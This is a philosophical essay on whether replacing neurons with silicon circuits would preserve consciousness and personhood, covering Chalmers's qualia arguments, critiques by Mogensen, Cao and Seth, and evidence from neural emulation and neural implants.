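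Healthy people may also fail to notice gaps in their experience. Some researchers think that consciousness comes in separate frames with nothing in between, and Mogensen takes the hypothesis seriously. People wouldn't notice these gaps because they wouldn't be conscious during them. This weakens Chalmers's complaint that swapping one neuron back and forth could make a patient's experience blink on and off. But it doesn't make Joe's case more plausible, because he is conscious the whole time.

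The best reply on Chalmers's behalf is that these doubts would also apply to ordinary people. An ordinary person's reports also result from signals in the brain, and if an unconscious duplicate is possible, the same signals can occur without any experience. Chalmers makes the same point when he worries that experience might already be shifting with the molecules in our brains. We can expect evolution to keep what neurons do fairly stable, but not the details that don't affect what they do, and he sees no principled place to draw a line except at function.

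A critic can draw the line between molecular turnover and replacement with chips, because neurons that renew their molecules are still living neurons. Someone who thinks consciousness requires neurons of some sort has no special reason to worry about molecular turnover, though someone who thinks it requires an exact chemistry does. A person can also distrust their eyes when a device alters the light and trust them the rest of the time.

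But one weakness of the comparison with the tree is that anyone can remove the device and look again, whereas nobody can check Joe's experience from outside. So the critic has no independent evidence that silicon is like the device rather than like ordinary glasses, which also stand between the eye and the tree but don't change its colour. A reader who began undecided about Robot still has no strong reason to move either way.

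### An experience that neither fades nor stops

Mogensen grants that conscious people judge their own experience well, but argues that the operation could end a patient's experience without producing a conscious person who misjudges their own. He starts from a biological view on which an experience is a certain pattern of brain activity, much as water is H2O. When chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point there is no fact about whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, though there is certainly no bronze of anybody else.

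Mogensen's argument works only if consciousness has a vague boundary, as baldness does. Under one theory of vagueness, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Some versions add degrees, so that a sentence is truer the larger the share of these ways on which it is true.

Suppose surgeons replace a patient's brain in ten equal steps while she watches a basketball game. Suppose also, for simplicity, that there are five acceptable standards for what counts as a brain, which require it to be at least 80, 70, 60, 50 or 40 per cent neural.

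| Steps completed | Neurons left | How true it is that she has the original vivid experience | How true it is that she has a fainter one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 100 to 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 7 to 10 | 30 to 0% | 0 | 0 |

After four steps, for example, her brain meets three of the five standards. She never sees pink instead of red, because on every standard she has either the whole vivid experience or none at all. So she is never definitely conscious and badly mistaken at any stage. No single step clearly ends her experience either. The claim that it was vivid after step four and gone after step five is true on only one of the five standards, the 60 per cent one, so it is 0.2 true. The corresponding claim about each of the other steps from the third to the seventh is also 0.2 true.

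Halfway through the replacement, the patient will still insist that she is definitely conscious, but she will be wrong, because it will be indeterminate whether she is. Mogensen points out that her mistake doesn't contradict any observed pattern, since there are no agreed examples of creatures whose consciousness is indeterminate.

On each standard, a different step ends the experience. Awkwardly, it is therefore completely true that some step ends it, even though this isn't true of any particular step. Other philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can discover, and on their theory a single neuron does make the difference.

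Mogensen argues that even this would be tolerable. Imagine writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing less hard each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Similarly, an experience could represent bright red until its physical basis is too degraded to represent anything. I find this more convincing if experience is brain activity. If separate laws connect the brain with experience, as Chalmers's dualism allows, those laws would still contain the sudden jump that Chalmers objects to.

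Mogensen is less persuaded by a mathematical defence of sudden loss that Sebastián and Martínez published in 2024. They suppose that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to the equation dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵, where L reflects the number of active neurons. When L has fallen slowly to −1/4, H can still be steady at about 0.7. If L falls any further, the only steady value left is zero, and vividness collapses. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think experience obeys such an equation. Besides, H still passes through every value between 0.7 and zero on the way down, and the equation alone doesn't determine whether it does so quickly or slowly.

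The ten-step example doesn't specify which neurons are replaced first. If surgeons began with the visual areas, we might expect the patient to lose her sight, keep her hearing and go on claiming to see, which would make her another case like Joe's. To avoid this, Mogensen also assumes that conscious brain activity is holistic, meaning that the neurons that encode a sound or a pain produce experience only as part of a larger pattern that binds them together with the rest. On this assumption, replacing the visual areas can't remove sight alone. Either the whole experience remains, or it is indeterminate whether any of it does, or all of it is gone. People who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex are not a counterexample, because their overall pattern lacks visual information, whereas the patient's chips still supply it.

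Both assumptions have drawbacks. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it obvious that there either is or isn't something it is like to be a given creature. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) includes this "determinacy" among ten features that may be essential to consciousness, and argues that introspection and conceptual analysis can't tell us which of the ten really are. Mogensen defends vagueness by arguing that consciousness evolved gradually, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious ancestors would be incredible. He adds that anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity already has a reason to think it vague. Vagueness may also create an ethical problem. If only conscious beings are persons, there may be no fact about whether killing the patient after step five would be wrong in the way that killing a person is.

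Holism has the strange consequence that surgeons could make it indeterminate whether a patient had a toothache without touching the neurons that encode the pain. It also conflicts with theories like Victor Lamme's, according to which local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Block holds a biological view of consciousness and favours a theory much like Lamme's, so he can't easily adopt Mogensen's solution.

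He may not need it, because local activity of this kind need not be available for report. If Lamme is right, even healthy people could have experiences that they can't introspect, and Chalmers's principle is doubtful anyway. Chalmers himself accepts holism, with some caveats, so he is open to Mogensen's objection. People who reject holism without adopting a local theory could still use the Fading Qualia Argument, and Mogensen allows that this position may be available.

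### A change that nobody experiences

None of this answers the Dancing Qualia Argument, in which flipping a switch between brain tissue and silicon would make an apple look blue instead of red without the person noticing. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let’s Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers’ Dancing Qualia Argument* that Chalmers confuses a change in a person's experience with the person experiencing that change.

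They imagine a man called Bob, who sees red when the switch connects his original visual cortex. They call the whole system with that cortex CarboBob and the whole system with the silicon one SiliBob, to avoid assuming that the two are the same individual. CarboBob's experience was red and SiliBob's is blue, but neither necessarily experiences the difference. Similarly, someone who arrives at a cinema for the nine o'clock tragedy doesn't see the programme change from the six o'clock comedy.

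To notice a change, SiliBob would have to compare the blue he sees now with the red that came before. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that remembering a colour uses some of the same mechanisms as seeing it. SiliBob's mechanisms are silicon, so he would remember the apple as blue. They also describe a version in which each flip of the switch destroys the whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. SiliBob would then be exactly as he would have been if CarboBob had never existed, so he would have no reason to be surprised.

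This is most persuasive when the whole brain changes, which Chalmers's limit of about a tenth rules out. Van Heuveln and colleagues think the amount makes no difference, because the colour depends on the visual cortex either way. But when only the visual cortex changes, almost everything else about Bob continues, including his interest in the apple. If he is one person throughout, he was seeing red a second ago and is now certain that it was blue. The account of memory explains his certainty, but it is still odd that an attentive man could be so wrong about what he saw a second ago. Chalmers could count this as another case of the gap he finds incredible.

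Schwitzgebel finds it less odd. After a blink, someone may see a slightly different shade of maroon and not notice, because people's concepts and memories of colour aren't that precise. Red and blue differ much more, but the brain would still have no concept or memory suited to tracking the difference. He also points out that a brain with a switch and a spare circuit is not organised exactly like one without them, though his argument doesn't depend on this.

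### How much support is left

Chalmers compares his thought experiments to Schrödinger's cat, which shows what each interpretation of quantum mechanics implies without proving any of them. His thought experiments similarly show that those who deny organisational invariance must accept that a rational person could be wrong about nearly everything he feels, or that it can be indeterminate whether someone is conscious, or that a single neuron can make the difference between being conscious and not. Schwitzgebel agrees that it would be more elegant to treat Henrietta and every patient in the chain as conscious and accurate about their experiences. But the people Chalmers wants to convince suspect that nature is less tidy than this, so elegance alone shouldn't persuade them much.

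Schwitzgebel reaches a conclusion similar to Chalmers's with a different argument. He reasons that the universe probably contains many intelligent species with very different bodies, and that humans would be remarkably lucky to be among the few made of the right material for consciousness. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's introspection, so the objections to Joe don't apply to it.

I think organisational invariance remains a reasonable hypothesis, and none of these critics offers evidence that silicon would fail to support consciousness. But the replacement case gives the hypothesis much weaker support than Chalmers thought. For those who believe a person must be conscious, this affects premise 2 of the argument against a special substance. If the surgeons promise only that each circuit will respond as its neuron would have, Henrietta plausibly keeps whatever made her a person, but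 the operation doesn't establish that she does.

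## Could a circuit do everything that a neuron does?

Philosophers disagree about whether Henrietta's experience survives, but they usually grant that her surgeons could build devices that respond just as her neurons would have. Premise 1 of the argument against a special substance depends on this assumption.

### Adding and firing

A neuron receives signals at its synapses, the junctions with other cells, many of which lie on fine branches called dendrites. It sends its own signals along a fibre called the axon. In the simplest model, each incoming signal pushes the cell's voltage up or down, the change soon leaks away, and the cell fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when the voltage reaches a threshold. Suppose each signal adds one unit, half of any rise drains away every ten milliseconds, and the threshold is five units. Five signals that arrive together make the cell fire, but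 the same five spread evenly over a tenth of a second do not.

A circuit can easily do this much. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, simulated an add-and-fire cell with 100 synapses and trained an artificial neural network to predict its spikes. Such a network consists of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strength of each connection. A network with only one unit between input and output predicted the spikes to the millisecond from the previous 80 milliseconds of input.

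Real neurons can do things that an adding cell cannot. For example, an adding cell cannot fire when either of two inputs is active but stay silent when both are. If each input alone is enough to reach the threshold, both together only push the voltage further above it. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which calcium channels allowed dendrites to solve this problem. The dendrites produced their largest pulses when stimulation just reached the threshold, and smaller ones when it was stronger.

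### How large a network copies one cell

To measure how much more a real neuron does, Beniaguev and colleagues used a detailed simulation of a large neuron from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. The simulation reproduces the cell's branching shape and the electrical behaviour of its membrane. They gave it random synaptic input and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes from the same input.

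Ordinary networks failed, even deep and wide ones. A network of a type designed for signals that unfold over time worked, using seven layers with 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage and scored 0.9911 on a standard measure of spike prediction. This means that, given one millisecond with a spike and one without, the network would rate the first as likelier to contain a spike about 99 times in 100. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the network had 9.2 million adjustable numbers.

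Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at synapses that let in current depending on the voltage around them. Because of them, the effect of one synapse depends on what its neighbours are doing. In the published version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), a network with one hidden layer could copy the cell once the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation.

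The figure of nine million numbers for one cell, discouraging for a brain with tens of billions of neurons, partly reflects the tool used. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a network with parts loosely modelled on those of a neuron, including internal memories that fade at different rates. It matched the same simulated cell to the same standard with about 53,000 adjustable numbers. A version that first added up the signals from neighbouring synapses, as a branch of a dendrite might, needed about 8,000. These networks needed fewer numbers because their designs built in better guesses about how the cell works.

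Human neurons may be harder to copy than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares simulated cells from the upper layers of human and rat cortex. Artificial neural networks predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell at every network depth tested. The human cell has more dendritic surface, more complicated branches and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage.

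These experiments support premise 1 for fast electrical signalling. A modest program seems able to predict spikes and voltages well. But the networks copied a simulation, so they could not reproduce anything that the simulation left out. The simulated cell also never learned anything, and the networks copied it only over fractions of a second. Spieler and colleagues found that memories lasting about 25 milliseconds were the most useful for the task, whereas a neuron in Henrietta's brain might respond differently today because of something that happened to it last week.

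### What the simulation leaves out

Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that philosophers have imagined neurons as much simpler than they are. Schwitzgebel summarises the biological details she emphasises, several of which would make it hard for a surgeon to replace neurons with chips.

A chip that replaced a neuron would have to reproduce the timing of its signals as well as the right response. A signal takes longer to travel along a longer fibre, so the lengths of axons and dendrites help to determine which signals arrive together, and small differences can have large consequences. A neuron's membrane also contains tens of thousands of ion channels, tiny gates that let charged particles through. These come in many kinds, and different chemicals affect different ones, so two neurons that respond identically to a test pulse might respond differently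 once a hormone or drug arrived.

Some signals do not pass through synapses. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads through cell membranes and acts on the machinery inside, so it can affect cells that have no connection with the one that released it. A chip with perfect electrical contacts would neither detect the gas nor produce it. Glial cells, once thought of mainly as support for neurons, also influence how neurons behave. Cao cites work on fruit flies in which astrocytes, a type of glial cell, directly controlled how the flies reacted when startled. Blood flow matters too, both for the amount of blood and for the particular chemicals it carries.

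Some changes in a neuron produce no immediate spike. A neuron may alter its receptors or the activity of its genes, and respond differently hours later. Cao suggests counting such internal changes as part of a neuron's output, because they affect how it will respond to future inputs. If they do count, a device that matched a neuron perfectly for one second might still be a poor substitute over a year.

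Cao argues that what a neuron does may require living cells, because a thing's function limits what it can be made of. Almost anything heavy can serve as a doorstop, but a contact lens has to be transparent, soft, permeable to oxygen and stable when wet, and few materials have all of these properties. She thinks the brain is more like the lens, because it evolved from cells that already had to keep themselves alive, and it uses the same processes for metabolism and handling information.

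Cells use the molecule ATP as fuel, for example, but neurons and astrocytes also release it as a signal. Adenosine, which cells produce as they break ATP down, acts on different receptors and makes people sleepy. A battery-powered chip would use no ATP, so its designers would have to add a system to release the right amounts of both chemicals at the right times. Each such addition rules out more materials and designs. Schwitzgebel concludes from Cao's work that a substitute that did everything a neuron does would probably have to be another biological neuron.

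Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, contrasts Cao's view with Ned Block's. Cao claims that a machine could not have the right organisation in the first place. Block thinks that biology contributes something to the mind beyond what it does, so a machine could have the right organisation and still lack consciousness because it was not biological.

### Would a finer copy do?

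Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, argues much as Cao does and also cites electric fields, through which neurons can influence one another without touching. An obvious response is to build a more detailed device. Mitchell Porter, who shares some of Parra's doubts about conscious computers, replied that such processes do not threaten the computational theory of mind and only mean that the simulation must be more detailed than people used to think.

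Parra answers that speed is also part of function. A self-driving car that takes several seconds to recognise a pedestrian does not do the same job as one that takes milliseconds, even if both always get the right answer. Cao similarly worries that a computer that could in theory calculate everything a neuron does might be far too slow or too large to replace one. Simulating the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computing.

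The worry is serious if the device must track every molecule, but the experiments on simulated neurons give some reason to doubt that it must. The full simulation of the rat cell required solving thousands of equations, and the network that copied its output ran several orders of magnitude faster. Predicting what a system will do is sometimes much easier than simulating every step. Nobody has shown whether this also holds for nitric oxide, glia and slow changes in gene activity.

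Replacing many neurons may also be easier, in one respect, than replacing one. A single chip surrounded by living cells has to exchange real chemicals with them, but if its neighbours are chips too, it can send them a message representing nitric oxide instead of releasing the gas. Chalmers uses this when he removes the converters between neighbouring chips. Mogensen notes that someone could accept that a silicon duplicate of a whole brain is possible and still doubt that surgeons could replace neurons one at a time. The possibility of a duplicate would be enough for the personhood argument if there were some other reason to think the duplicate was a person, but the gradual replacement was supposed to provide that reason.

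### What octopuses show about silicon

Confidence that other materials could do a neuron's work owes much to multiple realisability, the broader thesis that one kind of mental state can occur in systems made of very different materials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the thesis to a 1967 paper by Hilary Putnam, who was arguing against philosophers who identified each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. Humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were a single physical and chemical state, all these animals would have to share it, and so would any possible Martian in pain. Putnam thought it almost certainly false that they all share such a state.

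Others added that it is not unusual for one kind of thing to have many physical forms. A mousetrap, for example, is a mousetrap because it catches mice, whether it uses a spring, a cage or glue.

Multiple realisability is harder to establish than these examples suggest. According to *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020), it requires things that play the same role in interestingly different ways and belong to distinct kinds on some independent classification. A key and a keypad count as different ways of opening a lock, but a brass key and a steel key hardly do. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale object that philosophers have compared minds loosely and brains strictly. They argue that if "pain" is broad enough to cover humans and octopuses, an equally broad description of their brains may show a common state. In their view, a more detailed description would distinguish the brains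 but also the pains. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists Bechtel and Mundale with Cao among several critics who doubt that multiple realisability is as widespread as philosophers have assumed.

The octopus gives premise 1 little support. An octopus neuron could not replace one of Henrietta's, and the octopus brain is organised quite differently from hers. If octopuses feel pain, then pain does not require a human brain, or perhaps even anything very close to the human arrangement. But that doesn't show that anything other than living nerve cells could support pain, since all of Putnam's actual examples have nerve cells. His robots and Martians are imaginary, and Cao disputes, among other things, whether they are possible.

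### Why Chalmers can agree with Cao

Chalmers anticipated such objections. He says there seems to be no reason why an artificial neuron should be impossible in principle, given that artificial limbs already exist. He does not see why a technical obstacle, such as a lack of room in the skull for a chip, should affect the thought experiment. Gradual replacement would surely be possible between some pairs of systems, he argues, and it would be arbitrary to say that organisation determined experience only in those. His principle would also stand if silicon duplicates were impossible, because it doesn't imply that any exist.

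Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with it. Similarly, a club could genuinely offer a prize to anyone who runs a mile in two minutes, even if no human will ever run that fast.

Chalmers's argument survives if the operation turns out to be impossible, but the argument against a special substance needs a circuit that could actually replace a neuron. If only a neuron can do everything a neuron does, premise 1 is false, and it no longer follows that whatever made her a person is not neural material.

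Even so, Cao's argument would not show that humans are persons because they have neural tissue. One of her examples illustrates this, although she uses it for another purpose. The brain's greyish-pink colour plays no part in how it works, yet probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does. It would be absurd to infer that humans are persons because their brains are not green. A property can be unavoidable in every being with a certain kind of mind without being the reason such beings matter.

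Neural tissue differs from colour because it carries out the brain's functions. On Cao's account, it matters because of those functions, so if another material could perform them, her argument would give no reason to prefer neurons. Her view therefore counts against the replacement case but doesn't support the claim that living tissue confers personhood in its own right.

### What existing devices replace

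Engineers have been building artificial neurons for decades. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a circuit that Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas presented in 1991. When injected with a current, it produced the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex. In 2019 another group recreated ion channels on silicon chips. According to The Transmitter's *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits*, these chips mimicked neurons from the rat hippocampus and neurons that control breathing. They used a billionth of the power of earlier designs, and the researchers were using the device to adjust breathing and heart rhythms in live rats and sheep.

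Electronic devices can also respond to some chemical signals. In 2020 Scott Keene and colleagues connected an organic electronic device to living cells that release dopamine. The dopamine changed the strength of the artificial junction, much as experience changes the strength of a natural synapse. In 2025 a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported an artificial neuron that worked at about a tenth of a volt, close to the voltage of living neurons and much lower than earlier versions had needed. Low voltage makes it easier to connect a device directly to cells. These results suggest that electronics can deal with more than electrical pulses, but each device reproduces only a few of the features on Cao's list.

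Medical implants have the more modest aim of restoring an ability that a patient has lost. In 2011, Theodore Berger and colleagues tested a memory prosthesis in rats that had to remember which of two levers they had pressed and, after a delay, press the other one. The researchers recorded spikes in one part of the hippocampus and built a mathematical model to predict the spikes that would follow in the next part. They then used a drug to disrupt the signalling between cells, which impaired the rats' memory. When electrodes stimulated the second part with the pattern the model predicted, the rats' performance recovered.

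In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues tried a similar system in volunteers with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. The patients saw a picture and later had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation based on each patient's own patterns of activity improved short-term memory by about 37 per cent and memory after a longer delay by about 35 per cent.

The devices fall well short of replacing a hippocampus. They reproduced the timing of spikes in a small sample of cells during one kind of task, and the patients' own neurons stored the memory. But the rat experiment shows that a model that leaves out nearly all the chemistry inside the cells can supply a signal the surrounding tissue can use.

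A trial that Frank Holz and colleagues reported in 2025 comes closer to substitution. Their patients had lost the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina through age-related macular degeneration. Surgeons placed a chip two millimetres wide, with 378 light-powered elements, where those cells had been. A camera mounted on a pair of glasses projected an infrared image onto the chip, which stimulated the surviving cells of the retina. Of the 32 patients tested after a year, 26 could read at least two more lines of an eye chart than before. The restored vision is coarse and has no colour, but it let many of them read letters and words again.

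The chip does only part of what the lost cells did, but that is enough for the rest of the visual system to work with. The patients' reports of seeing are fairly convincing because the brain that produces them is intact. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about whether a chip could replace the parts of the brain on which experience depends more directly.

Cao does not dispute results of this kind. Her doubts concern the whole collection of states and processes that make up an ordinary mental life. She describes herself as agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, since far fewer of a neuron's properties will matter.

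### A duplicate or a good enough substitute

Surgeons can replace a failing heart with a mechanical pump. The patient lives, even though the pump, unlike a natural heart, doesn't release a hormone that helps control blood pressure. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* still treats total artificial hearts as duplicates, arguing that a duplicate needs only the causal powers relevant to whatever is under discussion.

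The paper explains the idea with a model of a forest fire, in which a burning tree ignites the trees next to it. A computer can simulate the fire with numbers that stand for trees, but nothing in the computer burns. If students arrange matches on a board and light one in the middle, heat spreads the flames from match to match, as it does from tree to tree in a forest. The matches duplicate the fire as far as the model describes it, but not what the model leaves out, such as the smell of pine or the effect on squirrels.

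Whether a device duplicates a brain likewise depends on how the brain is described. The paper considers a well-known model of the mammalian brain with a million neurons and half a billion synapses. To duplicate what that model describes, a device would need ions that move and junctions that respond to dopamine, so Chalmers's silicon chips would not qualify. If the brain is described by its computations, the material matters much less. Biology alone cannot settle which description is right for personhood, because that depends on what makes someone a person.

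Personhood does not require an exact duplicate. People's brains change how they work when they lose neurons with age, have strokes, take drugs that alter the chemistry of their synapses, or go colour-blind or deaf. Nobody thinks that these people have a weaker right not to be killed. If Henrietta left the hospital a little slower at sums, with a poorer sense of smell and no response to coffee, her friends would have no reason to doubt that she was a person.

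People who have recovered from strokes show that the exact organisation of a healthy brain is not necessary, but their brains are still made of neurons, so they do not show that neurons are unnecessary. They do lower the standard that a replacement must meet. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, accepts that the living material of the nervous system is crucial to its functions, but thinks that those functions may be multiply realised. A tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air that forms it changes, and the brain may similarly have patterns that survive a great deal of variation in individual cells. If the properties that make someone a person belong to such patterns, a circuit could preserve those properties even if it got many details of the neurons wrong. Cao is less confident that the brain has such patterns in a form that other materials could share.

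The lower standard has a drawback, because Chalmers's argument applies only to functional duplicates. Mogensen points out that replacing larger parts of the brain, without matching every neuron, might preserve everything the patient is able and disposed to do, which is the level of detail Chalmers requires. But a patient who has become slower at sums is no longer a functional duplicate of her former self, so organisational invariance does not guarantee that she has the same experiences, or any at all.

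Pelczar extends the guarantee much further, holding that two systems have the same mental properties if they have the same connections between inputs and outputs at the brain's outer boundary, whatever happens in between. Most functionalists reject this because of Blockhead, an imaginary machine that controls a human body by looking up every response in a gigantic table prepared in advance. Blockhead would behave like a person, but they doubt that it would have a mind. Pelczar accepts that it would, and uses a version of the Dancing Qualia Argument to support the claim as it applies to experience. Anyone who found that argument weak when only a tenth of the brain changed at a time will find it no stronger here.

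So someone who defends the argument against a special substance has to choose how closely the circuits must match neurons. If they must match exactly, Chalmers's reasoning gives some support to the claim that Henrietta stays conscious, but Cao gives good reasons to doubt that such circuits are possible. If they need only preserve her abilities, premise 1 is much more plausible, although nobody has yet replaced any part of a brain on which reasoning or self-awareness depends. Premise 2 then becomes harder to defend for anyone who thinks that a person must be conscious, though it remains easy to defend for those who, like Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, deny this.

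## Does consciousness need living tissue?

Cao questions what artificial neurons could do. Some philosophers and neuroscientists worry instead that even if Henrietta's circuits kept her talking, working and complaining of toothache, she might feel nothing, because nothing in her skull would be alive. Their view, biological naturalism, is that consciousness depends on properties of living systems and not on computation alone. If they are right, premise 2 of the argument against a special substance fails for anyone who thinks a person must be conscious.

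### Simulated storms

The term "biological naturalism" comes from John Searle. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth writes that Searle thought conscious states are higher-level properties of what neurons do, but are not reducible to it. On this view, neurons produce the feeling, but a complete description of their firing would leave out how the state feels to the person who has it.

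On this view, a program that describes the cells perfectly may still produce no feeling. The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Some people reply that a simulated person in the simulated storm would feel wet. Seth answers that this assumes a simulated person can feel, which is the point in dispute.

The comparison doesn't quite fit Henrietta. Her circuits send real signals to real muscles, much as a mechanical heart pumps real blood. But they might fail to produce experience, just as a mechanical heart fails to release the hormone that a living heart does. To show that they do fail, a biological naturalist has to identify something that matters to consciousness and that neurons have but circuits lack. Searle left it to scientists to discover what that is.

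### Staying alive

Seth's own proposal starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain has no direct access to the world and so predicts what signals the senses will send. It compares these predictions with the signals that arrive and uses the errors to improve its guess about what is there. Someone who glances into a dark hallway may see a burglar and then, at a second look, a coat on a hook. In Seth's view, what a person consciously perceives is the brain's current best guess.

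The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as those about heartbeat and blood pressure. It often changes the body to match these predictions rather than revising them, much as a thermostat heats a room to match its setting. When someone stands up, for example, the brain briefly raises her blood pressure, which prevents her from fainting. Seth suggests that emotions and moods arise from this kind of regulation, which would help explain why they feel good or bad. He infers that prediction may have originally evolved to keep the body alive, and that human experience makes sense only in light of that task.

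This alone gives no reason to think Henrietta has lost her feelings, because her heart and lungs are still alive and her circuits regulate them as her neurons did. To conclude that she has, Seth would also have to claim that the parts doing the regulating must be alive.

He supports it by pointing out that each neuron also maintains itself. He cites Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), who found that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. The same electrical pulse can therefore both send a message to other cells and help maintain the neuron. In a computer, by contrast, engineers deliberately keep the program separate from the upkeep of the hardware.

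Biologists call the continuous self-production of a living system autopoiesis, a term that Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in 1972. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes keeps remaking the system's components and maintains a boundary between the system and its surroundings. A living cell does this when it builds its own proteins and membrane, whereas a car factory makes cars rather than its own machinery and walls.

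To connect the upkeep of cells with experience, Seth uses the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how things that resist decay manage to persist. Suppose an organism expects a body temperature of about 37 degrees. If *p*(*s*) is the probability it gives to a signal *s*, the surprisal of that signal is −ln *p*(*s*). A reading with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of about 6.9. An organism that keeps getting very surprising readings will probably die soon. It can't measure its long-run average surprisal directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprisal:

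*F* ≥ −ln *p*(*s*)

Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing *F* means reducing prediction errors. So a brain that corrects its guesses and adjusts its body tends to stay in states in which it can survive. Metabolism also involves free energy, in the older sense of energy available to do work. Seth suggests that minimising one kind of free energy is, in some physical sense, the same as minimising the other, so that perception, bodily regulation and the self-production of cells form one continuous process.

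This step in his argument is the most ambitious and most needs support. Thermodynamic free energy is an amount of energy, whereas variational free energy measures how badly a model fits its data. Programmers already minimise variational free energy on ordinary computers. Seth cites results in physics that relate the two, including the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, but that minimum applies to circuits too. He acknowledges that researchers still argue about what the equivalence means, and says that his whole case may be wrong.

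Seth also observes that every known conscious being is alive, and concludes that biological naturalism is no more speculative than the view that computation is enough for consciousness. The comparison is fair, but the observation is weak evidence that life is required. Every known conscious being is also made of carbon compounds, yet he allows that living things made of something else might be conscious.

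### A robot that repairs itself

Autopoiesis, or self-production, has some features that people associate with having a mind. It separates a self from everything else, and it means that things can go well or badly for the system. Schwitzgebel grants this, but complains that advocates of the link between life and consciousness describe what makes the link appealing without explaining why a system that didn't produce itself couldn't also be conscious. A need to stay alive may well give a creature something to have feelings about, but it doesn't follow that a creature without that need would have no feelings.

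Schwitzgebel also doubts that requiring autopoiesis would exclude machines. He imagines a solar-powered robot that looks for energy, detects faulty parts and builds replacements from local materials. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it has to keep using energy to stay in one piece. Sensors detect cracks in its plastic shell, and tiny tubes release lacquer to mend them. It might also build copies of itself. Schwitzgebel thinks this robot would meet the minimal criteria for autopoiesis, though it wouldn't constantly remake its own parts at the chemical level, as cells do.

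Seth would probably deny that the robot qualifies. He accepts that a robot could have real needs for energy and repair, but he distinguishes these from autopoiesis, and he says living systems renew themselves at many levels, down to the single cell. A biological naturalist can therefore raise the standard until the robot fails, but would then have to explain why feeling should require self-production in each cell and not just in the whole creature. The robot has something at stake, since it will fall apart if it stops working. If that is what matters, Henrietta has at least as much at stake, because her brain will stop if her living body dies.

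*Can artificial systems become conscious?* argues more generally that simulated regulation differs physically from a living body's regulation, but that this difference alone doesn't show that consciousness requires biology.

### Rhythms in a fly's brain

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who draws on metabolism and the study of animals, argued in a 2016 paper summarised by Seth that replacing living parts of a brain with non-living ones would inevitably change how it works, partly because neural activity depends on metabolism. *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) develops this into an objection to the idea of a functional duplicate. Godfrey-Smith thinks systems are functionally similar only to some degree. If a process takes a millisecond longer in silicon, the altered brain differs from the original in what it does, and such differences will add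 up as surgeons replace more neurons.

Chalmers has a good reply, which is that neurons are noisy, so even the same neuron might have fired a millisecond later. A chip that stays within this normal variation does as well as the neuron itself reliably could. Godfrey-Smith answers that a neuron's activity also changes how it behaves later, so small differences will compound. He is probably right, but this doesn't show much about experience, since coffee also changes the timing of signals in the brain and the drinker stays conscious. Godfrey-Smith himself says his objection only reopens the question of whether biological details matter.

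He suggests that consciousness depends on two features of nervous systems working together: the network of cells that signal to one another at synapses, and the large-scale electrical rhythms that doctors record from the scalp as brain waves. These rhythms come partly from ion movements too weak to make a cell fire.

Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies in Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory. A 2003 study linked brain rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles a second with what looked like attention to objects. The rhythms responded to reward and were much weaker when the flies were in a sleep-like state. In 2020 Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates, so that the researchers could tell from a fly's brain activity which object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the researchers stimulated a reward circuit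 to make the smaller object more interesting, the flies attended to it more often, and the faster rhythms in their brains synchronized with its flicker.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that such rhythms help explain why experience is unified. A person may be looking at a face while half aware of an aching back and in a bad mood, and all of this affects how things feel. A brain-wide pattern that many senses can influence at once seems well suited to produce such a state.

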